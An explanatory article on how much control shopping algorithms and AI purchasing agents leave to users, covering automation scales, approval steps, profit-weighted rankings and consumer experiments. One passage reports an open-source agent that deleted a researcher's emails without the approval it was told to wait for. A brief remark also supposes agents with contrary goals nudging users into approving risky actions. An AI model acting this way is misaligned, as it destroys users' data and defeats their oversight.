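# How much control consumer algorithms leave to the user: from ranked options to automatic ordering and payment

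## What consumer algorithms do and where a person can intervene

A consumer algorithm is software that helps a person choose, order or pay for goods and services. The term covers price-comparison sites, the ranked results in an online shop, and AI assistants that buy a pair of headphones once the price drops. These tools differ in how much of the purchase they leave to the buyer. A flight-search site only collects fares. A purchasing agent is a consumer algorithm that can place an order and pay, and it may complete the transaction before its user hears about it.

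In *Algorithmic Consumers*, the law professors Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) used the title phrase as a name for purchasing agents. Earlier writers had mostly treated shopping software as an aid to comparison that left the decision to a person. But between 2000 and 2002, two MIT Media Lab projects, Impulse and MARI, were already negotiating with sellers on a shopper's behalf, closing a deal only when the shopper confirmed it. Many people still want that confirmation. In a survey of 25,590 people cited by Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) in *Preference Is Not Permission*, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let software complete a purchase on its own.

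### One household, five arrangements

Suppose a household is running out of laundry detergent. In the simplest case, a shop's website lists every detergent it sells, and someone in the household sorts the list by price, reads the labels and picks a bottle. The software only gathers and displays the options, although even a full list puts some products on the first page and others further back.

An assistant can instead cut the list to a few products and rank them. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, builds shopping guides that compare features, prices and reviews based on what the customer has said matters. The customer still chooses, but from a set the assistant selected.

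The assistant can also propose a single product. Alexa for Shopping's Scheduled Actions feature, for example, finds detergent at a set interval and puts it in the customer's cart. The customer then reviews the cart and checks out. This review is an approval step, where the user sees a specific purchase and accepts or refuses it.

A subscription keeps placing orders unless the customer intervenes. With Amazon's Subscribe & Save, the household picks a detergent once and chooses a delivery interval between a week and six months. Before each delivery, Amazon emails a reminder with the product and the price. The customer can skip that delivery or cancel the subscription until a cut-off date shown in the subscription details. Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, suggests that people who have received subscription items they didn't need may prefer the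 cart, even though it adds a step.

Finally, the household can give the software a standing instruction, which is advance permission to make purchases that meet stated conditions. Gal and Elkin-Koren's example is a washing machine from Samsung and IBM, built on technology that the companies revealed in 2015. It orders and pays for detergent by itself, then notifies the owner by smartphone.

| Arrangement | Who picks the detergent | What the household must do | If nobody acts |
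|---|---|---|---|
| All options listed | The household, from the full range | Search, compare, choose, pay | No purchase |
| A few ranked | The household, from a shortlist | Choose, pay | No purchase |
| One recommended for approval | The algorithm, subject to a yes or no | Accept, pay | No purchase |
| Reorder the user can cancel | The household, at sign-up | Nothing | Purchase |
| Automatic order with payment | The algorithm, within the standing instruction | Nothing | Purchase |

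Products do not always fit one row. Candy's *Amazon Dash Replenishment* page describes washing machines whose app counts wash cycles and triggers a new order when the detergent runs low. The order is automatic, but the owner gets an email and has 24 hours to cancel.

Moving from a shortlist to a single recommendation also removes the user's chance to compare products. In the economic model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an AI agent selects one product from everything available, and the consumer buys it if it is better than buying nothing. A household can therefore reject a detergent that is not worth having, but it cannot tell when the software has left out a better one, because it never sees the alternative. This does no harm in the model because the agent ranks products by the consumer's true preferences, and the results would be the same if the agent also made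 the final decision. Real households have no guarantee that their software ranks products this way.

### The four stages of an algorithmic purchase

Gal and Elkin-Koren divide an algorithmic purchase into data collection, analysis, decision and implementation. A person can intervene at each stage, but more effectively at some than at others.

During data collection, the software gathers information on what the household needs and what is on sale. Its sources may include the user's stated preferences, sensors, suppliers' websites, and traces such as past orders, searches and emails. The user can correct some of this information. A Samsung washer owner who sets up automatic reordering counts the remaining detergent pods, enters the number, and can adjust it later. Amazon's reordering service for connected appliances, Dash Replenishment, lets customers update their stock when they have bought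 supplies elsewhere. The household can therefore see and set its own stock figure, and it can stop the machine from sending data by disconnecting it. It can see much less of the data that a platform adds from other sources.

In the analysis stage, the software uses the data to forecast what a household will need and to compare products. Gal and Elkin-Koren imagine a consumer who adopts a second pet, so the software predicts that the household will need twice as much pet food. But the software might also mistake the extra laundry from two weeks of visiting relatives for a lasting increase. Users have the least control at this stage because they usually see the result of an inference but not the inference itself. Errors can also persist, because the software may add each purchase to its data and use it to predict the next one. A household unaware of a mistaken assumption also can't tell which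 products it missed as a result.

At the decision stage, the software applies its criteria to choose a product, a quantity and a time to buy. A user can set criteria beforehand, such as a price ceiling or a rule against perfume, and a designer can let the user change them or reject the result. Products vary in how much of this control they give the user. Samsung's set-up screens let the owner choose the detergent and how many pods should remain when the machine reorders. Companies have already shaped the options on such screens. Amazon tells appliance makers that it will work with them to identify the ideal reorder threshold and the list of matching products.

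Implementation covers negotiating, placing the order, entering the contract, paying and arranging delivery. A person can stop the purchase most decisively at this stage, by withholding approval or cancelling in time, but only if they know it is happening. Defaults matter a good deal. Customers who connect an appliance to Dash Replenishment without signing up for automatic orders get an alert when supplies run low and must reorder themselves. Those who sign up get an email when the service places an order.

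Shimizu and colleagues divide the end of the process more finely, into recommending, shortlisting, adding to the cart, going to checkout and purchasing. They count an AI model as having committed the user once it adds a product to the cart. The choice of cut-off made little difference for most of the models they tested, but Llama-4-Maverick often stopped at the cart. When product information was missing or contradictory, its commitment rate would fall from 77% to 10% if only checkout and purchase counted. The stricter count is better for the detergent household, because a bottle in the cart costs nothing until somebody checks out.

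### In the loop, on the loop, fully autonomous

A purchase has a human in the loop if a person must act before it can go ahead, as when the algorithm offers a full list, a shortlist or a cart awaiting review. A human is on the loop if purchases go ahead unless a person who is watching steps in, as with a subscription that sends a reminder email. In a fully autonomous purchase, the algorithm picks, orders and pays without a person deciding on that purchase. Researchers have also built numbered scales with more steps.

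The definition of a human on the loop depends largely on the person watching. A subscriber who never opens the reminders has the right to intervene but no occasion to use it. The washing machine that reorders one fixed brand is hard to classify for a different reason. Nobody decides on the individual order, but the owner chose the product, so the machine is autonomous only about timing.

*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to 1950s control engineering, chiefly missile fire control. The operator was one component in a feedback loop, and engineers wanted the operator's task to be as simple as an amplifier's. Later writers have used the phrase to mean training an algorithm, supervising one, or being involved in any way at all.

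Much of the confusion about whether a human is "in the loop" comes from not specifying which decision the term refers to. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, gives recommendation engines as an example of AI with the human out of the loop. No person approves each recommendation, and the guide accepts this because a customer can ignore a bad one. But the customer still decides whether to buy, so a human is in the loop for the purchase, which is the decision that spends the household's money.

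### Controlling a purchase and controlling its rules

A person who has no say over a particular purchase may still have set the rules for it by choosing the software, the brands it can consider and the most it can spend. Alexa for Shopping lets customers control both single purchases and rules. They can ask it to skip the next delivery, which changes one purchase, or to deliver every three months, which changes the rule for all later ones. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses a separate term, "human in command", for people who determine how an AI system functions at a high level, which is close to control over rules.

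Does control over the rules make up for losing control over the purchase? Gal and Elkin-Koren observe that the consumer chooses the algorithm while the algorithm selects the product, which leaves the consumer "always one step removed" from the decision. They take seriously the reply that choosing an algorithm is itself an exercise of autonomy, at a higher level. Their doubt is about transparency. If the household cannot tell how the software trades price against quality, it cannot set sensible rules or check afterwards that the software followed them. They compare such software to a car repair, whose quality the customer may be unable to judge even when the work is done, and they expect most people to accept the defaults, as they do with online contracts. (Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, takes up the wider question of what choice is for.)

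Setting rules in advance and approving each purchase fail in different ways. A rule set in January won't account for a skin allergy a child develops by June, but a parent who looks at the bottle before checkout might well catch the problem. The same parent, approving one bottle a month, could easily miss that the software has proposed the same company's brand all year. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) describes both forms of control in self-driving cars, where a maker can let the owner take back the wheel or customise the driving style and choice of roads. The paper proposes both as ways to protect the owner's *sense* of autonomy, which could survive even where the settings have very little effect.

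In some products, cancelling individual orders can also switch off the standing instruction to reorder. Candy suspends its reordering service after two cancellations, so a household that refuses two deliveries also pauses future automatic orders, perhaps without meaning to.

Detergent purchases are easy to control with rules. According to *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), delegation works best when people can state their preferences and easily verify the outcome, and when little is at stake, as with a $6 pack of batteries. A household knows what it wants from detergent and can tell within a wash or two whether it got it. Few people could write comparable rules for a wedding ring, one of the purchases that Gal and Elkin-Koren think most of us would make ourselves.

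### Who supplies the algorithm

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that whether an agent pauses for approval or continues unsupervised is a design choice. It matters who makes that choice, and the supplier of a consumer algorithm may be a seller, a platform, an independent provider or the user.

A detergent maker that offers a free reordering app wants to sell its own detergent, but a platform's interests are more complicated. Amazon runs the shop, sells advertising in it and supplies the assistant that recommends what to buy there. Volvoikar reports that Alexa for Shopping includes sponsored products in its recommendations, and that its automatic buying works only for items that Amazon itself fulfils. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that customers do not learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. In 2017, Gal and Elkin-Koren raised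 the possibility that a platform controlling both the algorithm and some of the suppliers would steer demand toward its own goods. They did not think this inevitable, partly because sensors in homes and appliances might spread the necessary data among more companies.

An independent provider doesn't sell detergent but still needs income, and taking a commission from sellers would recreate the conflict of interest. Gal and Elkin-Koren mention paying the provider a share of the customer's savings as one remedy.

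Users can also write their own software or run an open-source agent. This removes the supplier's commercial motive, but the software may still act against their instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval. By the researcher's account, the agent deleted emails without approval.

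A conflict of interest does more damage as the user sees fewer options. A household can compare a sponsored detergent with cheaper ones on a list, but an automatic order doesn't show the alternatives.

### Measuring influence

Influence is the rise, in percentage points, in the chance that people buy a product when the algorithm favours it:

influence = chance of purchase when favoured − chance of purchase when not favoured

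Suppose 10% of households buy a certain detergent when the algorithm does not favour it and 25% buy it when the algorithm does. The algorithm's influence is the difference, 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. Among 1,000 households, that means 250 buyers instead of 100. The same change is a 150% rise in sales, which looks much larger. Percentage growth can mislead when the starting point is low. For example, a product bought by 2% of households instead of 1% has doubled its sales with an influence of one point.

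Depending on the arrangement, an algorithm can favour a product by ranking it first, making it the only recommendation, or selecting it for an automatic order. If the selected order always goes through and the household would never otherwise have bought that brand, the chance of purchase rises from 0 to 100% and influence reaches its maximum of 100 points. If households cancel one in twenty of those orders, influence falls to 95 points. The measure doesn't show whether the buyer gains, so a switch to a better detergent and a switch to a more expensive, sponsored one can both score 15 points.

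## Scales that measure how much control the user keeps

Engineers began grading the division of work between people and computers decades before computers could shop for consumers. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles. An operator on the surface could move a vehicle's mechanical arm directly or let the computer handle a routine job, such as taking a nut off a bolt. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not.

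### Ten levels of automation

The table follows the widely cited version of the levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, with an example purchase for each level. The examples at levels 8 to 10 are hypothetical.

| Level | What the computer does | Consumer example | The user's say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Picking a bottle of detergent off a supermarket shelf | Must say yes |
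| 2 | Offers the full set of options | A shop's website that lists every detergent it sells | Must say yes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | An assistant's shortlist of three detergents | Must say yes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | An assistant that names one detergent, which the user then orders | Must say yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the user approves | An assistant that orders the detergent when the user taps "buy" | Must say yes |
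| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Candy's washing machine service, with 24 hours to cancel | **Must say no in time** |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the user | The Samsung and IBM washing machine, which notifies its owner of an order | Can react afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the user only if asked | A service whose orders appear only in an account history | Can react after checking |
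| 9 | Acts, and tells the user only if it decides to | A service that reports only the orders its software classes as unusual | Can react to reported orders |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the user | An agent that buys whatever it predicts a household needs and accepts no instructions | None |

At level 5 the algorithm buys only if the user approves, whereas at level 6 the user receives and is charged for the product unless they veto the order. At level 7 the user hears about the order too late to veto it and can only cancel or return it if the shop allows. A human is therefore in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards the purchase is fully autonomous, provided the algorithm also chose the product.

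Versions of the scale differ in their wording, and the differences can matter to a shopper. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes a computer at level 3 as prioritising the alternatives, as a shop does when it ranks 200 detergents. In the 2000 version, the computer narrows the alternatives to a few. A shopper can scroll to the last detergent in a ranking, but can't find one that the computer left off a shortlist.

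The scale also measures different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the user sees, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the user doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 in what the user is told afterwards. This makes Amazon's Subscribe & Save hard to place, because the initial choice of detergent belongs at level 2 but the repeat deliveries belong at level 6.

### Rating each function separately

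Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this problem by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own rating from low to high. Gal and Elkin-Koren divide an algorithmic purchase into four stages that nearly match these functions, so the method is easy to apply to shopping. Here are rough ratings for three products.

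| Function | Price comparison site | Assistant that waits for approval | Automatic reorder service for one brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: collects prices from many sellers | High: collects past orders, prices and reviews | Medium: counts washes from a starting stock the owner enters |
| Analysing it | Low: sorts by price | High: predicts when supplies will run out and compares products | Low: checks the remaining stock against a threshold |
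| Deciding | Low: the user picks | High: picks the product, quantity and date | Low for the product, high for the timing |
| Acting | None: the user orders from the seller | Medium: orders and pays after a yes | High: orders and pays without one |

On the ten-level scale, the comparison site would score 2, the assistant 5, and the reorder service 6 or 7, depending on whether the owner can cancel. By this measure, the reorder service takes the most control away from the household, although it can't switch brands once the owner has chosen one. The assistant can propose a new brand every month, so it may greatly influence which detergent sells even though it never spends money without permission.

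The separate ratings show this, but even four are a little coarse, because the reorder service's decisions alone require two.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the ratings to help designers of control systems decide how far to automate each function. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. Complacency is also a concern in shopping, but few people would mind losing their skill at routine purchases such as detergent. A household may care far more about the consequences of a wrong purchase.

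### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. In its hypothetical example, the user asks the same AI agent, with the same software and tools, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. An operator does the planning, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and a consultant advises it on what to investigate. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something like a password or approval for a consequential step. An observer only receives the finished report.

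The same roles work for buying detergent. The last column gives the controls that Feng and colleagues consider essential for each one.

| User's role | How the household buys detergent | Controls the agent must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The household does the shopping and asks the agent to compare two labels | The user manages the plan, and the agent acts only when called on or approved |
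| Collaborator | The agent checks prices while the household judges the ingredients | Either can hand work to the other, and both can see the progress |
| Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks whether price or perfume matters more | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| Approver | The agent picks a bottle and asks for a yes before paying | Requests for approval of consequential actions, and settings for when to ask |
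| Observer | The agent picks, orders and pays, and the household can read a log | An emergency off switch |

The older scale can put a consultant and an approver at the same level. Two shopping assistants that wait for a yes before paying are both at level 5, even if one asks what the household wants from a detergent before searching and the other chooses a bottle and then asks for approval. Feng and colleagues would call the first household a consultant and the second an approver, and the first has much more say over what goes in the cart. The approver role suits tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, although Feng and colleagues warn that users may lose interest and approve things carelessly.

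But their scale has a gap too, because it has no obvious place for the right to veto, which has its own level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An approver has to answer requests, while an observer can only shut the whole agent down. A household that can cancel one delivery and leave the rest of its subscription running fits neither role.

#### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. This is separate from capability, or how well the agent performs, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Even a crude agent can have a lot of autonomy if its task is narrow enough, as with a washing machine that places and pays for a repeat order when a counter reaches five. If autonomy is a design choice, a supplier can't justify removing the approval step just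 by showing that its software has improved.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that only has a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The washing machine also has little agency, since it can buy only one product from one shop. An assistant with a web browser and a saved payment card could buy almost anything, even if it asks first. Limiting what an agent can buy gives the household a kind of control that the agent's autonomy level doesn't measure.

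Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by testing how much help it needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and evaluators place it at level 5, the observer level, if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person gives it progressively more help, beginning with approvals and rejections, until it succeeds. This test is hard to reconcile with their own distinction between capability and autonomy. A clumsy shopping agent would need more help than a skilful one, so it would count as less autonomous even if both had the same permission to spend.

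One proposal is for an outside body to use such evidence to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Connecting a shopping assistant to a saved payment card would presumably require renewal.

Even a certified level describes the role the developer intended for users, who may not know what that role is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite research by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role when using an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Participants also hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. A shopper in that position might type "find me some detergent" without knowing whether the agent will list options or place an order.

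### Whether automation and control can rise together

On all of these scales, the user's part shrinks as the machine's part grows. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this trade-off is unnecessary and that designers should usually aim for high automation and high human control together. The paper measures the two on separate axes, which gives four combinations:

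- **High automation, low control:** airbags and pacemakers, which must act faster than a person could.
- **Low automation, high control:** playing the piano or baking, where people enjoy doing the work themselves.
- **Low automation, low control:** simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps.
- **High automation, high control:** a phone camera, which sets focus and exposure but shows the picture beforehand and lets the user tap a different point to focus on.

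Shneiderman illustrates the four combinations of automation and control with pain-relief devices. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation or control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors adds automation, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger puts the patient in control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains the limits to the patient.

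Ways of buying detergent fall into similar categories. A fixed monthly delivery that the household can't adjust resembles the drip. A machine that counts washes with a sensor and orders detergent with no chance to cancel is highly automated but gives the household little control, and it can't detect a child's new allergy. Buying by hand gives the household full control but leaves it with all the work. An agent that combines high automation with high control would predict when the detergent will run out and order within a price limit. It would show the household each order and the reason for it a few days ahead, and let them change the brand or cancel.

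This agent combines high automation with high control over *timing*. It works like a thermostat, another of Shneiderman's examples. The resident sets a temperature and can see the current reading, while the heating keeps the room at the chosen temperature. A household can likewise ask for new detergent when five pods remain and see whether it arrives in time.

A bad choice is much harder to notice when an agent picks a product and shows only that one than when a phone camera picks what to focus on. The camera shows the whole scene, so the user can see that it has focused on a bush instead of a friend. If an agent shows only one bottle, the user doesn't see the alternatives.

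For any single purchase, the trade-off between automation and control remains, because the software either waits for the user's approval or orders without it. Shneiderman's argument succeeds if control means being able to understand, correct and stop the software, but more automation still reduces the user's control if it means having chosen the particular item bought. Shneiderman acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they do, a supplier can easily describe its own product as high on both.

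The two axes still help in judging whether a product has a good reason to give its user so little control. An airbag does, because nobody could approve its deployment in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem and gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before their supervisors can react. A detergent order can nearly always wait a day for the user to veto it. There is more reason to skip approval when a brief price drop triggers the purchase, though the household may prefer missing a bargain to buying something it doesn't want.

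Too much human control can also cause problems, a danger that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-control. For example, two people in the same household might each order detergent on the same afternoon. A limit like the pain pump's lockout, such as one order a fortnight unless somebody overrides it, would prevent this while still letting them choose the detergent.

### How defenders of the levels reply

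Sheridan makes only modest claims for the levels. When critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, Sheridan replied that the original report was never meant to. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan had also expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people took the levels. In a later exchange among specialists, covered in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". This defence leaves the scale usable as a way of describing arrangements, but gives little support for treating the levels as a measurement.

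Others make the stronger claim that a system's degree of automation helps predict how people will perform with it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern drawn from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In this pattern, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but performance suffers more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Something similar might happen if a manufacturer shrank its detergent bottles without changing the price. Someone comparing bottles in a shop could notice at once, while a household with automatic deliveries might take months.

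Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect carries over to complex real-world settings. Wickens and colleagues reply that the two found no effect from the degree of automation but had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite Price's 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines depend on large amounts of human performance data fitted to each new design. The dispute concerns people whose job is to supervise a system. A household may not think of itself as supervising its washing machine, so the research gives only a rough idea of how shoppers would behave.

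Endsley takes a middle position in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. The level of automation remains a useful choice, but designers must also choose which function to automate and when, and the level for a task can change as needs change. A purchasing agent could require approval for its first three detergent orders, then give the household 24 hours to veto each later one, and require approval again whenever the price or brand changed. This answers part of Shneiderman's objection, because the household keeps more control over unusual orders while routine ones stay automatic.

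### What the levels leave out

On any of these scales, the level doesn't show whether a purchase can be undone. Suppose one agent orders detergent at level 7 from a shop with free returns, and another books a non-refundable flight at level 5. The detergent buyer can return the bottle despite having had no say beforehand, while the traveller could refuse the flight only before it was booked. Shneiderman lists reversible actions among the principles of good design and notes that market managers with adequate records can often repair the damage after trading algorithms cause sudden crashes. Feng and colleagues' off switch is weaker in this respect because it stops the agent from doing anything more but doesn't recall a parcel already in the post.

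The levels also don't reflect how much money is at stake. An agent that buys a $6 pack of batteries and one that buys a $900 refrigerator can have the same level. Feng and colleagues partly solve this by letting an approver set conditions. A household might ask to approve anything over $20, for example, and the agent would then operate at different levels for different purchases. But a price limit won't catch every purchase that deserves attention. A $5 trial that renews at $40 a month wouldn't need approval at sign-up, and Feng and colleagues recognise that agents may struggle to tell which actions are consequential.

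Frequency changes the picture again, because a level describes one decision and a household makes many. A simple estimate combines all three considerations:

expected yearly loss = orders per year × chance that an order is wrong × money lost on each wrong order

Suppose a service reorders a $12 bottle of detergent every month, 5% of its orders are wrong, and the household can't return any of them. The expected loss is 12 × 0.05 × $12 = $7.20 a year. If the household also approves two $400 flights a year, with the same error rate and no refunds, the expected loss on the flights is 2 × 0.05 × $400 = $40. Mistakes on the flights cost more even though the household approved each one. Frequent purchases also give people more chances to notice an error and correct the reorder rule, although constant requests for approval can make each approval less meaningful.

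Finally, the levels don't measure whose interests the algorithm serves. The operator of an underwater vehicle had no reason to suspect that a manufacturer had paid for the computer to favour its parts. Feng and colleagues come closest to the problem when they warn that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Shneiderman warns that malicious actors can manipulate recommender systems to influence what people buy. Both describe something going wrong, whereas a shop may promote its own detergent as an ordinary part of its business. Two assistants that each suggest one bottle both belong at level 4, even if one raises a sponsored brand's chance of purchase by two percentage points and the other by thirty.

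## Ranking and recommending while the user still chooses

When a household orders its own detergent, it approves every purchase, but software has usually shaped the choice beforehand. A shop's algorithm filters the catalogue, so some of the shop's 200 detergents never appear. It ranks the rest and labels a few, for example as "sponsored" or "best seller". A conversational assistant can go further by naming two or three brands and arguing for one of them.

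Conversational assistants make the filtering especially hard to check. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can generate a set of brands in reply to a prompt instead of picking them from a fixed catalogue. The user then has no inventory to compare the answer with.

### A ranking score with a weight on profit

A simple ranking algorithm scores every product and sorts them from highest to lowest:

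ranking score = predicted preference + weight × platform's profit

The predicted preference is an estimate of how much this user would like the product at its current price. The weight sets how many points of preference a dollar of profit is worth. Here are three detergents at three settings of the weight.

| Detergent | Predicted preference (out of 10) | Platform's profit | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 |
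|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | $1 | **8.0** | **8.4** | 8.6 |
| Citrus | 7 | $3 | 7.0 | 8.2 | **8.8** |
| Luxury | 5 | $4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The citrus detergent overtakes the plain one once the weight passes 0.5, because its extra $2 of profit outweighs its one-point deficit in preference. The luxury detergent would need a weight above 2 to come first. A modest weight on profit therefore tends to promote a product that is slightly worse for the user, which is harder to notice than a bad one. The user also can't work out the weight from the order, since weights of 0 and 0.4 produce the same list.

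The effect of a ranking depends on how shoppers respond to it. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) presents an economic model in which a prominent product has two advantages. Buying it saves shoppers the effort of searching further, and its position may persuade them that it is better if they believe the algorithm puts good products first. A "sponsored" label can weaken that belief, but it doesn't make searching easier.

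Sales figures alone can't show the effect of position, because good products tend to be near the top already. Expedia, the travel site, avoided this problem by showing some customers hotels in random order. In the data that *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) draws on, about 30% of searches returned hotels in random order. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used this experiment to show that a hotel's position affects whether people look at it. Among the hotels they looked at, position had no further effect on which one they booked.

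But being seen at all is a large advantage. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay found that Amazon shoppers stayed on the first page of results in 72.1% of searches.

### The UK government's headphone experiment

*Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024) reports a test, commissioned by the UK government, of how much different ranking algorithms change what people choose. In February and March 2023, 8,009 UK adults visited a simulated shop selling 432 fictional pairs of headphones, 15 to a page. They stated their budget and what they wanted, such as wireless headphones or noise cancellation, and ranked these features by importance. They then picked the pair they would buy, without spending real money.

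The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which between them saw four kinds of ranking:

- **Random:** the products appeared in no particular order.
- **Consumer-focused:** the algorithm scored each product on how well it matched the person's preferences and budget, with more weight on the features that mattered most to them.
- **Commercially focused:** the algorithm still considered preferences but favoured expensive products. Half the catalogue consisted of copies of the other half at a 20% higher price, and these copies got extra points.
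- **Income-based:** the algorithm ignored preferences and showed people with higher household incomes more expensive products first.

The remaining groups saw the consumer-focused or commercially focused ranking with an added feature, such as a label. The table compares the four rankings by how people's choices differed from their best match, the product with the highest consumer-focused score for them.

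| Ranking | Typical position of the best match | Share who chose it | Average spending compared with its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 214th | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Consumer-focused | 1st | 19.3% | £3.41 more |
| Commercially focused | 14th | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Income-based | 159th | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

Putting the best match first instead of in a random position raised its chance of selection by about 17 percentage points. The commercially focused ranking eliminated most of that gain, even though it usually put the best match in roughly the first 14 places. Most people didn't look far, and even with the random ranking, 67% chose one of the 15 products on the first page.

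People also spent £4.55 more on average with the commercially focused ranking than with the consumer-focused one. Human and Jones estimate that a similar difference across the UK headphone market would total about £46 million a year. That figure is speculative, since people may be more careful with their own money and real headphones have brands. The income-based result is even harder to interpret because that group, unlike the others, had no spending limit.

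The best match may not have been what people wanted, either. The researchers showed it to everyone who had picked something else, and 43% of them said they wouldn't switch. But even without these people, more participants chose the best match with the consumer-focused ranking (32%) than with the commercially focused one (14%).

#### Whether disclosure helped

People didn't seem to notice whose interests the ranking served. In all four groups, 73% found the website trustworthy. Opinions differed only after the researchers explained how the rankings worked. Then 73% called the consumer-focused ranking fair, compared with 62% for the commercially focused one.

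The experiment provides little evidence about whether an explanation beforehand would have protected anyone, because the researchers tested one only on the consumer-focused ranking, where people had little reason to be wary. One group saw a banner stating that the shop had ordered the results using the information they had given. The banner made no significant difference, as 20% chose their best match with it and 19% without it.

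They tested a "sponsored" label on the commercially focused ranking, attaching it to the products in first, second and fifth place. The share of people choosing one of those three products fell from 38% to 30%. Yet average overspending barely changed, from £7.79 to £7.71, and people were no more likely to find their best match. Those who avoided the labelled products probably chose others that the same algorithm had also placed near the top. A label calling the products the shop's own choice had no significant effect.

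Another group could re-sort the products by price. People liked this feature more than any other, but only 13% of the group used it. Those who put the cheapest first spent £5.04 less than their best match cost, while those who put the most expensive first spent £58.29 more. Both chose products that fit their stated preferences less closely than people who kept the original order did. Only 133 people used the feature, and they may have wanted something different from the start.

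### Whether people can choose the better algorithm

If people can't easily correct a bad ranking, perhaps they could choose a better algorithm instead. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested this with lotteries that paid $10, $5 or nothing. Choosing between lotteries is a little like choosing between products by their reviews. Some people prefer a product that nearly everyone finds decent, while others accept a few one-star ratings for a better chance of something excellent.

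Participants first stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of a 50% chance of $10. Schleef used the answer to estimate how averse to risk each person was, and so how much they would value any lottery. They then chose from lists of ten lotteries, which an algorithm had selected from sets of 20 and put in order. One algorithm ranked the lotteries purely by their value to the participant. The other also took account of what each lottery would cost a platform to provide:

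platform score = value to the participant − expected payout

Both terms run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. The formula resembles the detergent score, except that the platform gains by paying out less.

Suppose a cautious person would accept $2.50 instead of a 50% chance of $10. In Schleef's model, the platform scores an option by subtracting its expected payout from its value to this person, with both scaled so that $10 equals 1. A guaranteed $5 has a value of 0.71 and an expected payout of 0.50, so it scores 0.21. A lottery with equal chances of $5 and $10 has a value of 0.85 and an expected payout of 0.75, so it scores only 0.10. The platform's algorithm would rank the guaranteed $5 first, even though the lottery never pays less than $5.

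The 284 people in the final sample made ten choices with each algorithm. They knew that the algorithms differed but not how. They chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the participant's algorithm, compared with 21.3% with the platform's. They also looked about two places further down the platform's lists, but this only partly made up for the worse ranking. The lotteries they chose from those lists had an expected payout about $0.70 lower, from a baseline of roughly $6.

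Schleef then gave participants $1 to spend on influencing which algorithm they would use for ten more choices. By default, each algorithm had a 50% chance of being used. Participants could pay $0.02 for each percentage point they added to the chance of getting the one they preferred, so certainty cost the full $1. On average, they paid $0.14 towards the algorithm that served them better.

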